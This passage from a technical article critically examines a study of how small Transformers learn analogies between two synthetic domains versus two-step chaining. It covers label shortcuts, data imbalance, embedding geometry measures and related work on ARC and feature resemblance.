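3. Follow r from F(y). The entity it reaches is F(x).

In the example, the solver goes from c back to b, from b to q, and from q by r₄ to s. It could also go from c back to a, from a to p, and from p by r₂ to s. With 10 entities in each domain and one analogical fact withheld, there are nine such routes, and all give the same answer.

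The local facts therefore contain all the information needed for the "leap", as they did with the planet and the electron. If there is a leap, it is in how the model computes the answer.

The derivation is poorly suited to a small Transformer. Its first step is a reverse lookup, from a target to its source, which training never rewards. Starting with an arrow that leaves x only moves the reverse lookup to the last step. From c, the solver can follow r₆ forward to b and cross to q, but must then find the entity from which r₆ leads to q. The default model also has only one layer, which leaves little room for three lookups in a row. Training has more likely built the match into the model's vectors before the model receives the question, but the test score cannot confirm this because it would be the same either way.

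### Finding the answer by elimination

Each run withholds one of the 10 analogical facts, so it tests a single fact. The other nine counterparts all appear after f in training, so the model could find the last one by elimination, without knowing any relation. In the example, p and q are taken, which leaves s. Testing a single fact also makes the measurements coarse, because the model's top answer in each run is either right or wrong, and the paper averages over three runs.

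Training does not encourage elimination, however. Whenever the model learns an analogical fact, the update raises the score of the right answer after f and lowers the scores of the other tokens. The withheld counterpart is never the right answer after f during training, so these updates only lower its score. The model can therefore get the test fact right only if something other than the analogical facts raises that score enough to overcome this effect.

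Several variants in the paper are also evidence against elimination. The models failed to learn the analogy when they had only 100 labels or when the researchers removed too many of the atomic facts. Their accuracy fell as the researchers randomly replaced more of the copied labels. None of these changes affects which counterparts have already appeared after f, so a model that relied on elimination alone should have done equally well in all these variants.

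Larger domains weaken the shortcut. In one variant with 100 entities, 50 in each domain, withholding a tenth of the analogical facts would leave five candidates for a model that ruled out every counterpart it had seen. Adding more domains helps less. Another variant divides the same 100 entities into five domains of 20, with a separate mapping token from the first domain to each of the others. Withholding a tenth of the facts for each token would leave only two candidates.

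A cleaner control would add a few entities to the second domain that have no counterpart in the first. They would appear in atomic facts but never after f, so a model could not use elimination to distinguish them from the right answer. Even without this control, the variants make elimination an unlikely explanation, but they also show that the results depend heavily on the labels.

### Labels that work almost like names

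Ordinary relations hold between many pairs of things. Many bodies revolve around others, and each relationship in Hinton's trees averages about four facts per family (52 facts across 12 relationships). But in the default version of Minegishi and colleagues' task, hardly any label occurs more than once per domain.

The expected number of repeats is easy to work out. Ninety arrows form 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. In 360 of these pairs both arrows leave the same entity, so their labels must differ. Each of the remaining 3,645 pairs has the same label with a probability of 1 in |R|, where |R| is the number of labels available. The expected number of pairs with a shared label is therefore

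3,645 / 10,000 ≈ 0.4 with 10,000 labels, and 3,645 / 100 ≈ 36 with 100 labels.

Since a domain has only 90 arrows, at least 9,910 of the 10,000 labels never occur in the data. Raising |R| to 10,000 therefore mainly prevents labels from repeating, rather than teaching the model thousands of kinds of relation.

A label that occurs once in each domain identifies a pair of corresponding arrows. In the example, r₄ leads to c in the first domain and to s in the second, so c and s must be counterparts. This inference requires only those two facts and no analogical fact about any other entity. The model needs the facts containing f only to learn what f means. The inference resembles chaining, except that the shared term is a relation and the solver has to read one of the facts backwards.

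Unique labels also make it hard to tell matching roles from matching properties. "Is the target of r₄" is true of exactly one entity in each domain, so a model could treat it as a property shared by c and s, much as finches and pikas share feathers in the data of Xu and colleagues. Gentner's theory requires more than finding a shared property. When the same relation holds between many pairs, one shared relation does not determine which objects correspond, so the solver has to find a pairing that fits several relations at once.

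The models fail with 100 labels, even though a solver that compared whole sets of labels could easily identify the counterpart. An entity has nine outgoing labels and shares all nine with its counterpart, but on average it shares only 9 × 9 / 100 ≈ 0.8 with any other entity in the second domain. Minegishi and colleagues take the failure as a sign that models need diverse relations to tell entities apart. It could also mean that these models depend on nearly unique labels and cannot combine several ambiguous ones. The failure does not prove this inability, because the models might succeed with 100 labels under different training settings.

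The labels make it useful for the model to treat counterparts alike. To complete both "b r₄" and "q r₄", it can use r₄ to determine the role of the answer and the source to determine only the domain. Melz had to impose this division between role and family, but here training on the ordinary atomic facts would favor it. Researchers can only find out whether training produces it by inspecting the vectors.

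### A shortcut in the chaining test

Nearly unique labels cause a more serious problem for the compositional test, which is supposed to measure chaining. Given "a r₁ r₄", a model should follow r₁ from a to b and then r₄ from b to c. But in the first domain r₄ leads only to c, so a model that ignores r₁ and uses a only to tell which domain it is in will also answer c, without finding b.

In the default setting, this shortcut would almost always work, because an arrow has only about a 0.8 percent chance of sharing its label with any other arrow in its domain. The training data also reinforces the shortcut. Each arrow can be the second step of eight paths through three entities, all ending at the same entity. Most of those paths are in the training data, so it contains many examples in which the last label determines the answer regardless of what comes before it. The shortcut would also be easier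 than real chaining for the default model, because a single layer has little room for two successive lookups.

With 100 labels, more than half of the arrows share their label with another arrow in the same domain, so the shortcut becomes unreliable. Yet Minegishi and colleagues report that compositional accuracy improved smoothly in all the settings they tried, including that one. This is some evidence that the models may also use the first relation, at least when the shortcut is unreliable.

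At the default setting, though, a good score on the compositional test does not show that a model chains facts. The paper argues that analogy and chaining rely on different mechanisms, largely because the two test scores respond differently to changes in the data and the model. If the model earns part of its compositional score by reading the answer off the last relation label, that shortcut may explain some of the difference. A fairer comparison would use a small set of labels that each occur many times, as in Hinton's family trees. The last relation would then not be enough to identify the answer, and the model would have to work out the middle entity.

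## When small models learn the analogy

Minegishi and colleagues trained their models on all three types of fact at once, and the models learned in a regular order. They first fitted the facts in their training data, then began to answer the withheld compositional questions, and only later began to give the right counterpart for a withheld analogical fact. In some settings, they never learned to give the right counterpart.

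The default model is a very small Transformer, with one layer, one attention head, and vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers train it with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's learned numbers. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 0.0001. Each adjustment, or step, uses a batch of 32 facts, although the paper's table of settings gives 64. The model goes through the training data 100 times, and the results are averages over three runs.

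Chaining can also be learned very late, so coming last does not make analogy the more advanced ability. The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* describes a Transformer that had fitted its training facts after 14,000 steps but could not yet draw new conclusions from them. It became almost perfect at this only after about 50 times as many steps. In the two-domain task, chaining may come early partly because the relation labels are nearly unique within each domain, so a model can often answer from the last label and the first entity's domain, without finding the entity in between. The order can also depend on how the data is built. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which diffusion models, which can generate images from text, learned to handle new combinations in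 an order that followed the hierarchy of concepts behind their training data.

### Nine examples against 1,296

Analogy may also come last because the model gets so few examples of it. With 10 entities in each domain, the two domains together have 180 atomic facts and 1,440 two-step paths through three different entities. Withholding a tenth of the paths for the test leaves 1,296 for training. Of the 10 analogical facts, nine are for training and one is for the test. The model trains on 144 times as many examples of chaining as of analogy. If the researchers built compositional facts only in the first domain, as a literal reading of their definitions suggests, the ratio is still 72 to 1.

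If training uses every fact equally often, analogical facts make up 0.6 percent of what the model processes, and fewer than one batch in five contains any. A one-layer model in the paper had learned the analogy by step 1,000. At 32 facts per step, it would by then have processed about 190 analogical examples and 28,000 compositional ones. It would have processed each fact of either kind about 20 times, but it would have had only nine different analogical facts from which to learn what the mapping token f means.

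The amount of data alone can determine which stages a model goes through. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* studied how language models learn to compare entities. With a small amount of synthetic data about the task, the models went through two phases but never solved it. With a large amount, they went straight from a rule of thumb based on how common each entity was to the correct solution.

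### Changing the data

Minegishi and colleagues varied the data, the training settings and the size of the model. Chaining and analogy often responded differently:

| Change | Effect on chaining | Effect on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| More entities | Slower, in step with the fit to the training data | Much slower |
| Fewer relation labels | Still learned | Learned and then lost at 1,000, never learned at 100 |
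| More compositional facts withheld | Slower | Little effect |
| More analogical facts withheld | Little effect | Never learned when 90 percent are withheld |
| Weight decay | Learned even at 1.0 | Faster at 0.01 and 0.1, never learned at 1.0 |
| Larger batches | Generally faster | Generally faster |
| Wider vectors | Steadily better | Best at 128 and 256, worse at 64 and 512 |
| More layers | Better | Often worse, unless the learning rate is adjusted |

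The researchers attribute the effect of more entities to the relational structure becoming harder to capture. But adding entities also makes analogical facts rarer, because their number grows in proportion to the size of a domain, while the number of two-step paths grows roughly with its cube. With 50 entities in each domain, only about one training fact in 4,800 would be analogical, compared with one in 165 by default. With 10,000 labels available, the chance that an arrow shares its label with another arrow in its domain would also rise, from 0.8 percent to about 21 percent.

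Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Withholding 90 percent of the compositional facts would raise the analogical share of the training data from 0.6 to 2.7 percent, so the model should learn analogy sooner if rarity were the only obstacle. But the group found that the share withheld made little difference to analogy. This may be because compositional facts also help the model match the two domains, since the same pairs of labels occur in both. Withholding them would then make analogy less rare but also remove some of that help.

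Withholding 90 percent of the analogical facts is a much harsher test than it may seem, because it leaves a single training example, such as "a f p". A model can fit that example by answering p whenever it reads f, regardless of the entity before it, and nothing in the data shows that f stands for a mapping. A person who knew only that example could not be sure what f meant either, though Minegishi and colleagues take the model's failure as a sign that analogy is intrinsically difficult. Withholding the same share of compositional facts would still leave 144 examples, 16 times as many as analogy gets by default.

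### The ability that disappears

Models trained with 100 relation labels never learned the analogy, while those trained with 1,000 learned it and then gradually lost it during training. The paper calls 1,000 a very large number, although its default is 10,000. With 1,000 labels, about 3.6 pairs of arrows in each domain would share a label, so the loss happened in an intermediate case where only a few labels are ambiguous.

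During the decline, the model assigned a lower probability to the right counterpart, while the vectors of the two domains moved out of alignment. The group compares this to findings that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can also appear during training and later fade.

Nothing in the training directly preserves the ability. A model can store nine counterparts individually without matching the domains, and updates on those nine facts keep lowering the score of the withheld counterpart. If the match between the domains weakens, the model may still predict its training facts well, so further training may do little to restore the match. This explanation is speculative. Even if it is wrong, a test at the end of training can miss an ability that the model had earlier, so researchers have to test throughout.

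### Training settings and model size

The default model is trained without weight decay, which pulls every learned number, or weight, slightly towards zero at each training step. Researchers often use weight decay to discourage memorisation, and it features in many explanations of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. One explanation is that smaller weights steer a network towards more general solutions. The benefit of mild decay for analogy fits this explanation, but the failure at a decay of 1.0 does not. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that shrinking the weights is not enough, and that analogy may need a more structured arrangement of the model's vectors.

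Strong decay may also affect rare tokens more. The token f occurs in nine training facts, while each relation label in use occurs in about 31, so the embedding of f gets fewer corrections to offset the constant pull towards zero. The settings can also matter for chaining, although it was robust here. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that limiting a model's complexity helps it combine known operations in new ways.

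Larger batches generally sped up learning. They may help especially with analogy because a larger batch is more likely to contain at least one analogical fact.

The results for width are harder to interpret. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned the analogy, and learning it was harder for those with 512 than for those with 128 or 256. Overfitting could explain the difficulty at 512, since a model with more capacity can memorise nine examples more easily, but it wouldn't explain the failure at 64. The researchers used the same learning rate for all model sizes in these comparisons, and the best learning rate often changes with width, so the training settings could explain part of the effect.

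Models with more layers often did worse at analogy under the default settings, but deeper models reached high accuracy when the researchers tried a range of learning rates. The researchers therefore warn that the original result can reflect the optimisation rather than a limit of the architecture. The depth results don't support the idea that models get worse at analogy as they grow, only that analogy is sensitive to how researchers train the model.

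### Looser versions of the task

The default task is unrealistically tidy, and the group relaxed several of its conditions. One variant removed arrows, so that entities were no longer related to every other entity in their domain. The models failed to learn the analogy when too many arrows were missing. In principle, a solver can identify the counterpart of an entity with a unique label from just one arrow that survives in both domains, but the models evidently need more evidence.

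Another variant replaced a fraction of the copied labels with random ones, and analogical accuracy fell steadily as the fraction grew. Each entity has nine outgoing and nine incoming arrows, so even if half of the copied labels were wrong, it would still share about nine of its 18 labels with its counterpart and hardly any with other entities. A solver that compared whole sets of labels would therefore almost always find the right answer, so the models appear to match the domains in a cruder way.

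Minegishi and colleagues divided 100 entities into two domains of 50, four of 25 or five of 20, and gave each domain after the first its own mapping token. The models learned the analogies in all three versions, and they learned fastest with five domains. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of entities in each domain. The proportions in the training data are consistent with this explanation. With a tenth of the facts withheld as usual, about one training fact in 450 would be analogical with five domains, roughly ten times the share with two.

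The group also tried the task without a mapping token. The model received three entities from the first domain, followed by the counterparts of the first two, and had to give the counterpart of the third. For the domains a, b, c and p, q, s, the prompt would be "a b c p q" and the answer s. Models could still learn this, but it was harder and their accuracy levelled off lower. The order of the entities still shows which ones correspond. This variant tests analogy only if c and s never appear together in any other training sequence.

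### Whether different sensitivities mean different mechanisms

Minegishi and colleagues infer from these experiments that analogy relies on qualitatively different mechanisms from chaining. But the imbalance in examples could also explain why the two abilities respond differently to the same change. An ability that a model learns from nine examples is likely to be more fragile than one it learns from 1,296, even if both use the same mechanism.

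For a fairer comparison, researchers could train the model on only nine compositional facts and see whether chaining becomes equally sensitive to weight decay and width. They could also repeat the analogical facts more often, which would balance how often the model trains on each ability but not how varied the examples are. Adding many more domains, each with its own mapping token, would provide more analogical facts, though still only a few per token.

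The group also takes it as a sign that analogy is distinct that withholding facts of one type had little effect on the other. But two sets of chaining examples can be just as independent. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues with invented biographies, adding two-step examples about some people left accuracy on two-step questions about everyone else at 1 or 2 percent, even though both sets of questions required the same kind of reasoning. The wording in the group's paper also varies. Here it calls analogy "a qualitatively distinct form of compositional reasoning", which is a weaker claim than that analogy is something other than composition.

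The failure with 100 labels is better evidence for the group's view. Changing the number of labels doesn't change the number of examples of each type, so the imbalance can't explain why analogy failed with 100 labels and succeeded with 10,000. The failure also counts against one way of chaining, in which the model makes three lookups, from c back to b, across to q and forward to s. Repeated labels would not disturb these lookups, because arrows that leave the same entity always have different labels. A model that had learned to chain them should therefore have succeeded with 100 labels too.

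## What analogy looks like inside a small model

If the small models don't reach a withheld counterpart through a series of lookups, they need some other way to get from c to s. Minegishi and colleagues propose that they do it with a single addition. During training, the embeddings of the two domains move into matching arrangements, which the group calls structural alignment. When the model later reads "c f", the mapping token f collects c's vector through attention and adds its own vector to it. The sum lies close to the vector of the counterpart:

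target ≈ source + f.

On this account, f stores a fixed displacement from any entity in the first domain to its counterpart in the second. The model learned f from other entities, but the same displacement leads from c to s if the two occupy corresponding positions in their domains.

### From king and queen to the mapping token

The idea is older than Transformers. Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*, describe arithmetic on word vectors as one of the first general ways in which neural networks solved verbal analogies. In the standard example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen. Rearranged, this becomes

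queen − king ≈ woman − man,

so the step from the male word to the female word is about the same for royalty as for everyone else. A related method called TransE, which *Why PairDiff works?* (2017) describes, gives each relation a vector r of its own. It judges whether the relation holds between two entities h and t by the length of h + r − t, which is near zero if adding r to h leads to t. The mapping token f would do the same job as r. But with king and queen, a researcher does the arithmetic on stored vectors, while here the model has to do it as part of producing an answer.

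A shared displacement is also what we would expect if training had found the division that Melz built into a network by hand, with one part of each vector for the role and another for the family. Suppose that

c = role + domain₁ and s = role + domain₂.

Then s − c = domain₂ − domain₁. The role cancels out, so the difference is the same for every pair of counterparts. A model could therefore learn it from nine pairs and apply it to the tenth.

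### How one layer can do the addition

The addition requires very little machinery. For the prompt "c f", attention changes the vector at the position of f to

new x = h_f + a h_c W + (1 − a) h_f W,

where h_c and h_f are the two embeddings, a is the attention weight on c, and W is attention's learned matrix. If a is close to 1 and W leaves the entity's vector largely unchanged, the result is roughly h_c + h_f. The feed-forward network can then adjust it before the model compares it with the unembeddings.

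W could also rotate or stretch the entity's vector, and the feed-forward network could do much of the computation. The simple formula is therefore a hypothesis about what the layer has learned. Minegishi and colleagues support it with three measurements, which they track throughout training alongside the probability the model gives to the right counterpart.

### Energy, attention and parallelism

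The first measurement, Dirichlet energy, is low when counterparts have similar embeddings:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the squared distance between two embeddings, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair of counterparts twice, once in each order. In the small model, energy falls substantially before the model starts to answer correctly. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings show the same change. The two domains have no matching structure at the start of training and are clearly aligned after 1,000 steps.

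The second is the attention weight a, which tends to rise before performance improves. This is limited evidence of analogy, because a model that merely memorised the nine training pairs would also need to attend to the source entity. Before attention acts, the vector at the position of f contains nothing about that entity, so a one-layer model must attend to it to give different answers to "a f" and "b f".

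The third, parallelism, tests the addition more directly. It is the cosine similarity

cos(h′_t − h_s, h_f),

where h_s is the embedding of the source entity, h′_t is the unembedding of the target and h_f is the embedding of f. It is 1 if f points in exactly the direction from source to target, and 0 if it is perpendicular to that direction. Parallelism rises together with performance, for withheld facts as well as training facts.

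Energy uses the target's embedding, while parallelism uses its unembedding. When the model answers "c f", it uses the embeddings of c and f and the unembedding of s, but not the embedding of s. If the model stores the two sets of vectors separately, as the paper's notation suggests, the closeness of the embeddings of c and s cannot directly produce the answer, though it could help indirectly by changing what the model learns during training. Parallelism is the more relevant measurement because the model uses all three of the vectors that parallelism is computed from.

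### An example with six points

Energy and parallelism can also disagree about the same set of vectors. A small example in two dimensions shows how, using one vector per entity for both input and output. Put a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (0, 1), then shift each by (3, 0) to get its counterpart, so that p is at (3, 0), q at (4, 0) and s at (3, 1). Every counterpart is exactly 3 units to the right of its source, so parallelism is perfect if f is (3, 0). The squared distance is 9 for each of the three pairs, and each pair counts twice, so

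E = 2 × (9 + 9 + 9) = 54.

If we halve every vector, energy drops to 13.5, although the arrangement has exactly the same shape.

Now put the counterparts on top of the original three points, but in a cycle: p at b's position, q at c's and s at a's. The steps from source to counterpart are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), so

E = 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8.

This energy is the lowest of the three, but the steps point in different directions and add up to zero. No single f could take every source to its counterpart. Even the best choice of f gives an average parallelism of only 0.14.

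| Arrangement | Energy | Energy divided by total | Mean squared distance to right counterpart | Mean squared distance to wrong counterparts | Best average parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by (3, 0) | 54 | 0.28 | 9 | 10.3 | 1 |
| Shifted, all vectors halved | 13.5 | 0.28 | 2.25 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Cycle | 8 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The third column uses a correction from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), which divides the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of items. This removes the effect of scale, so the first two arrangements get the same value, but the cycle still gets the lowest. Comparing the distances to right and wrong counterparts works better here. An entity is closer on average to its own counterpart than to the other entities in the second domain in the shifted arrangements,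 but farther from it in the cycle.

A little algebra explains the disagreement. Let dᵢ be the step from the i-th source to its counterpart, n the number of pairs, and d̄ the average step. Then

E = 2n‖d̄‖² + 2Σᵢ‖dᵢ − d̄‖².

The first term depends on the length of the average step, and the second on how much the individual steps differ from it. The shifted arrangement's energy of 54 comes entirely from the first term, while the cycle's energy of 8 comes entirely from the second. The addition works only if the second term is small compared with the first, which we can't determine from the total energy. If the energy were zero, counterparts would have identical embeddings, so an entity's embedding would not indicate which domain it belonged to.

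Parallelism also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on length. With f = (0.3, 0), parallelism would still be perfect, but a + f would be far from p. Even when a + f equals p exactly, the model can give the wrong answer, because a Transformer scores candidates by multiplication rather than by distance. In the shifted arrangement, a + f is (3, 0), which gives p a score of 3 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9 and q a score of 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 12, so the model would answer q. This doesn't happen if all the unembeddings have the same length, and a model with 128 dimensions has plenty of room to arrange its vectors suitably. But whether the addition works depends on details that none of the three measurements covers.

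### When energy rises again

Minegishi and colleagues report that embedding vectors can keep getting longer after accuracy has levelled off, and that energy can then increase slightly while the model performs as well as before. This makes it harder to interpret the model with 1,000 relation labels, whose energy rose as it lost the analogy. The group concludes that overfitting disrupted the alignment. They may be right, but longer vectors would also raise the energy, even if the arrangement kept its shape. Dividing by the total, or comparing right and wrong counterparts, would help separate the two explanations.

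The earlier fall in energy cannot be due to the vectors growing, because growth raises energy. Parallelism also rose as the model learned the analogy, which rules out anything like the cycle. Together, these measurements are good evidence that the successful model's vectors have roughly the structure required for the addition to work.

With the default settings, the group found clear alignment in a one-layer model but hardly any in a four-layer model. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to fit the training facts without aligning the domains. But deeper models did learn the analogy with better learning rates, so they are a better test of whether analogy requires aligned embeddings. If their embeddings turned out not to be aligned, the answer would be no, perhaps because later layers can match the domains. In the pretrained Gemma and Llama models the group also examined, energy falls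 from layer to layer rather than over the course of training.

### Relations as interactions between vectors

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compares displacement with another way to represent a relation, the bilinear form, in which a matrix for each relation determines how the vectors of two entities interact. The paper used probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network's vectors. In a model that could also use its facts in reverse, a bilinear probe became much more accurate in the middle layers.

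Minegishi and colleagues trained a bilinear probe on their model's entity embeddings. It judges whether a particular relation holds between two entities from the score

eᵢᵀ W eⱼ,

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings and W is a matrix that the probe learns (not the attention matrix above). The probe was 81.1 percent accurate. This number is hard to judge without knowing how many of the test pairs really had the relation. Because the labels are nearly unique, a probe that always answered "no" would score over 99 percent on the full set of pairs.

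The group also measured how f interacts with W, which bears more directly on analogy. If we move both entities by f, the score becomes

(eᵢ + f)ᵀ W (eⱼ + f) = eᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWf + fᵀWeⱼ + fᵀWf.

If multiplying W by f gives zero on both sides, the last three terms vanish and the score stays the same. Moving to the other domain would then leave every relation intact, as the definition of the mapping requires. A "null-space ratio" fell from 0.624 to 0.108 during training, which the group takes to mean that f came to interact very little with the relation. The paper gives no formula for the ratio, however, and this interpretation makes sense only if the ratio measures the part of f that W does not remove. If it instead measured the share of f inside the null space of W (the vectors that W turns into zero), a fall would mean more interaction.

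### Why timing does not establish the cause

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational. That energy falls before accuracy rises is consistent with alignment causing the ability, but alignment could also be a by-product of learning the ordinary facts. Counterparts appear with the same relation labels, so training may give them similar vectors whether or not the model uses the similarity to answer questions with f. (For a different task and a simplified model, Xu and colleagues prove that training can align the vectors of similar items.)

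Minegishi's group took Dirichlet energy, a measurement that has been disputed, from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. That team gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, and the model had to continue with a word next to the current one on the grid. The energy, calculated here over neighbouring words, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The team concluded that the model reorganised its vectors to match the grid and that this allowed it to do the task.

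*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. The model can solve the task by retrieving the words that followed the current word earlier in the list. Some attention heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. When Arditi applied one round of this mixing to random vectors, the grid appeared in them. Switching off 32 of the heads that retrieve what came next cut the model's accuracy from about 90 to 40 percent but left the grid visible.

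Lepori and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to apply a new rule, such as "move two places down", to a grid the models had learned from a prompt. The open-weight models' hidden states encoded the grid, but the models largely failed to use it. These experiments don't refute the account of the small model, because they studied hidden states that change with the prompt and that account is about embeddings that change during training, but they do show that a model can have an internal structure that matches a task without using it to solve the task.

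A better test is to change the vectors and observe the answers. In a preliminary version of this test, Park and colleagues shifted a word's hidden state along the two main directions of variation to another word's position on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the shift. The geometry therefore has some influence on the output, though the group says it is not a full explanation.

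Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used better controls. They computed the average difference between hidden states for a grid and for a ring, then added it to the hidden states while the model processed a walk on a ring. This moved the model's preference about 45 percent of the way towards the grid. Adding a random vector of the same length, or one computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels, had almost no effect.

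Researchers could run a similar test on the small model that loses its analogical ability. They could save one copy while the model still gives the right counterpart and another after it has stopped, then transplant the entity vectors and f from the earlier copy into the later one. If alignment produces the ability, the right answer should return. As controls, they could transplant the same vectors with the counterparts shuffled, or make random changes of the same size. Transplanting embeddings and unembeddings separately would show which of them matter. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, since the rest of the model may have adapted to the later vectors.

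### A network with the displacement built in

Another question is whether a shared displacement would be enough if a network had one from the start. Dats (2026), in *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, built such a network and tested it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

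The network has an encoder, which turns each grid into vectors, and a decoder, which turns vectors back into a grid. Between them is a step with no learned numbers. For each example pair, it subtracts the vectors of the input grid aᵢ from those of the output grid bᵢ and averages over the grid to get a single difference δᵢ. It then averages over the n pairs and adds the result to the new grid c:

x̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ and answer = decode(c + x̂).

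The average x̂ is the vector that minimises Σᵢ‖δᵢ − x̂‖², which measures the same kind of disagreement as the second term of the energy formula. The decoder never receives the example pairs, so x̂ carries all the information it gets from them about the transformation.

Dats compared this network with a GPT-style Transformer that used about four times as much computation and had no built-in displacement. Both trained from scratch on generated examples of ARC tasks. On 400 test tasks, the displacement network solved 6 percent and the Transformer 3 percent. With further training on each test task's own examples, the displacement network solved 26 percent and the Transformer 19 percent. A larger displacement network, with about as much computation as the Transformer, solved 8 percent without the further training and 33 percent with it. Most of the benefit came from using one displacement for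 the whole task. A version that worked token by token solved 3 percent, or 15.5 percent with the further training.

So a displacement can be enough for some tasks, and building it in helps compared with this baseline, but even the best version failed on two thirds of the tasks. An earlier attempt by Thoms and colleagues to use vector arithmetic on ARC solved only 2 percent of the official test. These low scores do not show that displacement is the bottleneck, since the errors may come from the encoder or decoder. However, a built-in displacement is not necessary for doing well on ARC. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the tasks as turning one image into another and reached 60.4 percent with a standard vision Transformer, also trained from scratch and then adapted to each task.

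Dats also reports that the average cosine similarity between differences was 0.92 within the same task and 0.01 across different tasks. But the network uses one displacement for all the pairs in a task, so training favours encodings in which those pairs agree. The result shows that a network can learn such encodings, but it doesn't show that an ordinary Transformer would develop them by itself.

The displacement may also only label the transformation while the decoder carries it out, which would give the displacement a smaller role than the formula suggests. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) used pretrained image encoders with no training on ARC and subtracted each input grid's vector from its output grid's vector. A single difference was a good enough label to identify which of 794 tasks it came from with up to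 87.2 percent accuracy. Adding an averaged difference to a new grid's vector also helped to pick the right answer from a list of candidates. To produce an answer from scratch, however, they had to train a separate generator with more than 600 million parameters.

Haim and McNamee also found that parallel differences can arise without learning. The average difference for a task pointed in much the same direction as the difference for a new pair from that task, but this was equally true of an encoder with random weights. An input grid and its output often share much of their content, so even a random encoder can preserve some regularity in how they differ. Minegishi and colleagues' entities are arbitrary symbols with no such shared content. If their vectors start out random, parallelism should start near zero, so its later rise reflects learning. The small model is also less able to use f merely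 as a label, because it has only one layer to turn the source and f into a particular entity.

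## Transfer between similar items, and whether chaining is a case of it

In the two-domain task of Minegishi and colleagues, counterparts need different vectors because the right answer for c is s, not c itself. Xu and colleagues study a kind of analogy in which two items can have nearly identical vectors because the right answer is the same for both. From "chair is used for resting", "sofa is used for resting" and "sofa is classified as furniture", a model should conclude that a chair is furniture too. This task has no domains to match and no mapping token to interpret. If training gives "chair" and "sofa" similar internal vectors, whatever the model learns about sofas will also affect its answers about chairs. Xu and colleagues call this mechanism feature resemblance, prove when it arises in a simplified model, and argue that two-step chaining can work the same way.

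### The task and the simplified model

Each analogy consists of three training facts and a test question:

| Role | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity fact | chair, used for | resting |
| Similarity fact | sofa, used for | resting |
| Attribute fact | sofa, classified as | furniture |
| Test question | chair, classified as | furniture |

In symbols, the training facts are (a, r₁) → b, (a′, r₁) → b and (a′, r₂) → c, and the test is (a, r₂) → c. The theory covers N analogies of this form, which share the two relations but have different items, properties and attributes. The experiments on artificial data used 100 analogies, so a model that had learned only to answer r₂ with one of the 100 attributes would be right 1 percent of the time.

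The model is one attention block followed by a linear layer. Attention forms a weighted average x of the embeddings of the item and the relation, and a matrix V turns it into the hidden vector Vx. The model then gives each possible answer k the score

score(k) = λ wₖ · Vx,

where λ is a fixed number and wₖ is a vector for that answer. (In the paper, wₖ is an average of several learned vectors.)

Some of the assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The embeddings are all perpendicular to one another, so at the start the embedding for "chair" is no more similar to the one for "sofa" than to the one for "volcano". The last layer is linear, unlike a real feed-forward network. Training first adjusts attention and V while the answer vectors keep their random starting values, then adjusts only the answer vectors, whereas ordinary training adjusts everything at once.

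### Why a shared answer aligns two vectors

When the model trains on "chair, used for", the update that raises the score of "resting" moves the chair's hidden vector towards w_resting. Training on "sofa, used for" moves the sofa's hidden vector in the same direction. After a while,

V·chair ≈ p + g w_resting and V·sofa ≈ q + g w_resting,

where p and q are the random starting vectors and g grows with training. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If p, q and w_resting all have length 1, the cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors is therefore about g²/(1 + g²). It is 0 at the start, 0.5 when g is 1 and 0.9 when g is 3.

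The model then learns to answer "furniture" for the sofa, which moves w_furniture towards the sofa's hidden vector. Since the chair's vector is almost the same, the chair's score for "furniture" rises too. The relation still determines whether the model answers with a use or a category.

Theorem 1 covers joint training, in which the model learns all three facts together. The attribute fact now gets in the way a little, because it pulls the sofa's vector towards "furniture" and away from the chair's. Xu and colleagues compensate by including κ copies of the similarity facts for every copy of the attribute fact. Once training has moved the vectors far from their starting values, the same reasoning gives a similarity of roughly

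κ / √(κ² + 1),

or 0.71, 0.95 and 0.98 for κ = 1, 3 and 5. This is a back-of-the-envelope estimate and not a formula from the paper, but it comes close to the 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94 that the group measured in a one-layer model. The theorem states that, with high probability over the random starting values, the trained model fits its training facts and answers every test question correctly. In the experiments it did so for all three values of κ, so transfer doesn't require the vectors to be nearly identical.

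### Similarity first or similarity last

Theorem 2 concerns a model that learns both similarity facts first and the attribute fact afterwards. The result is

cos(V·a, V·a′) = 1 − o(1) and test error = 0,

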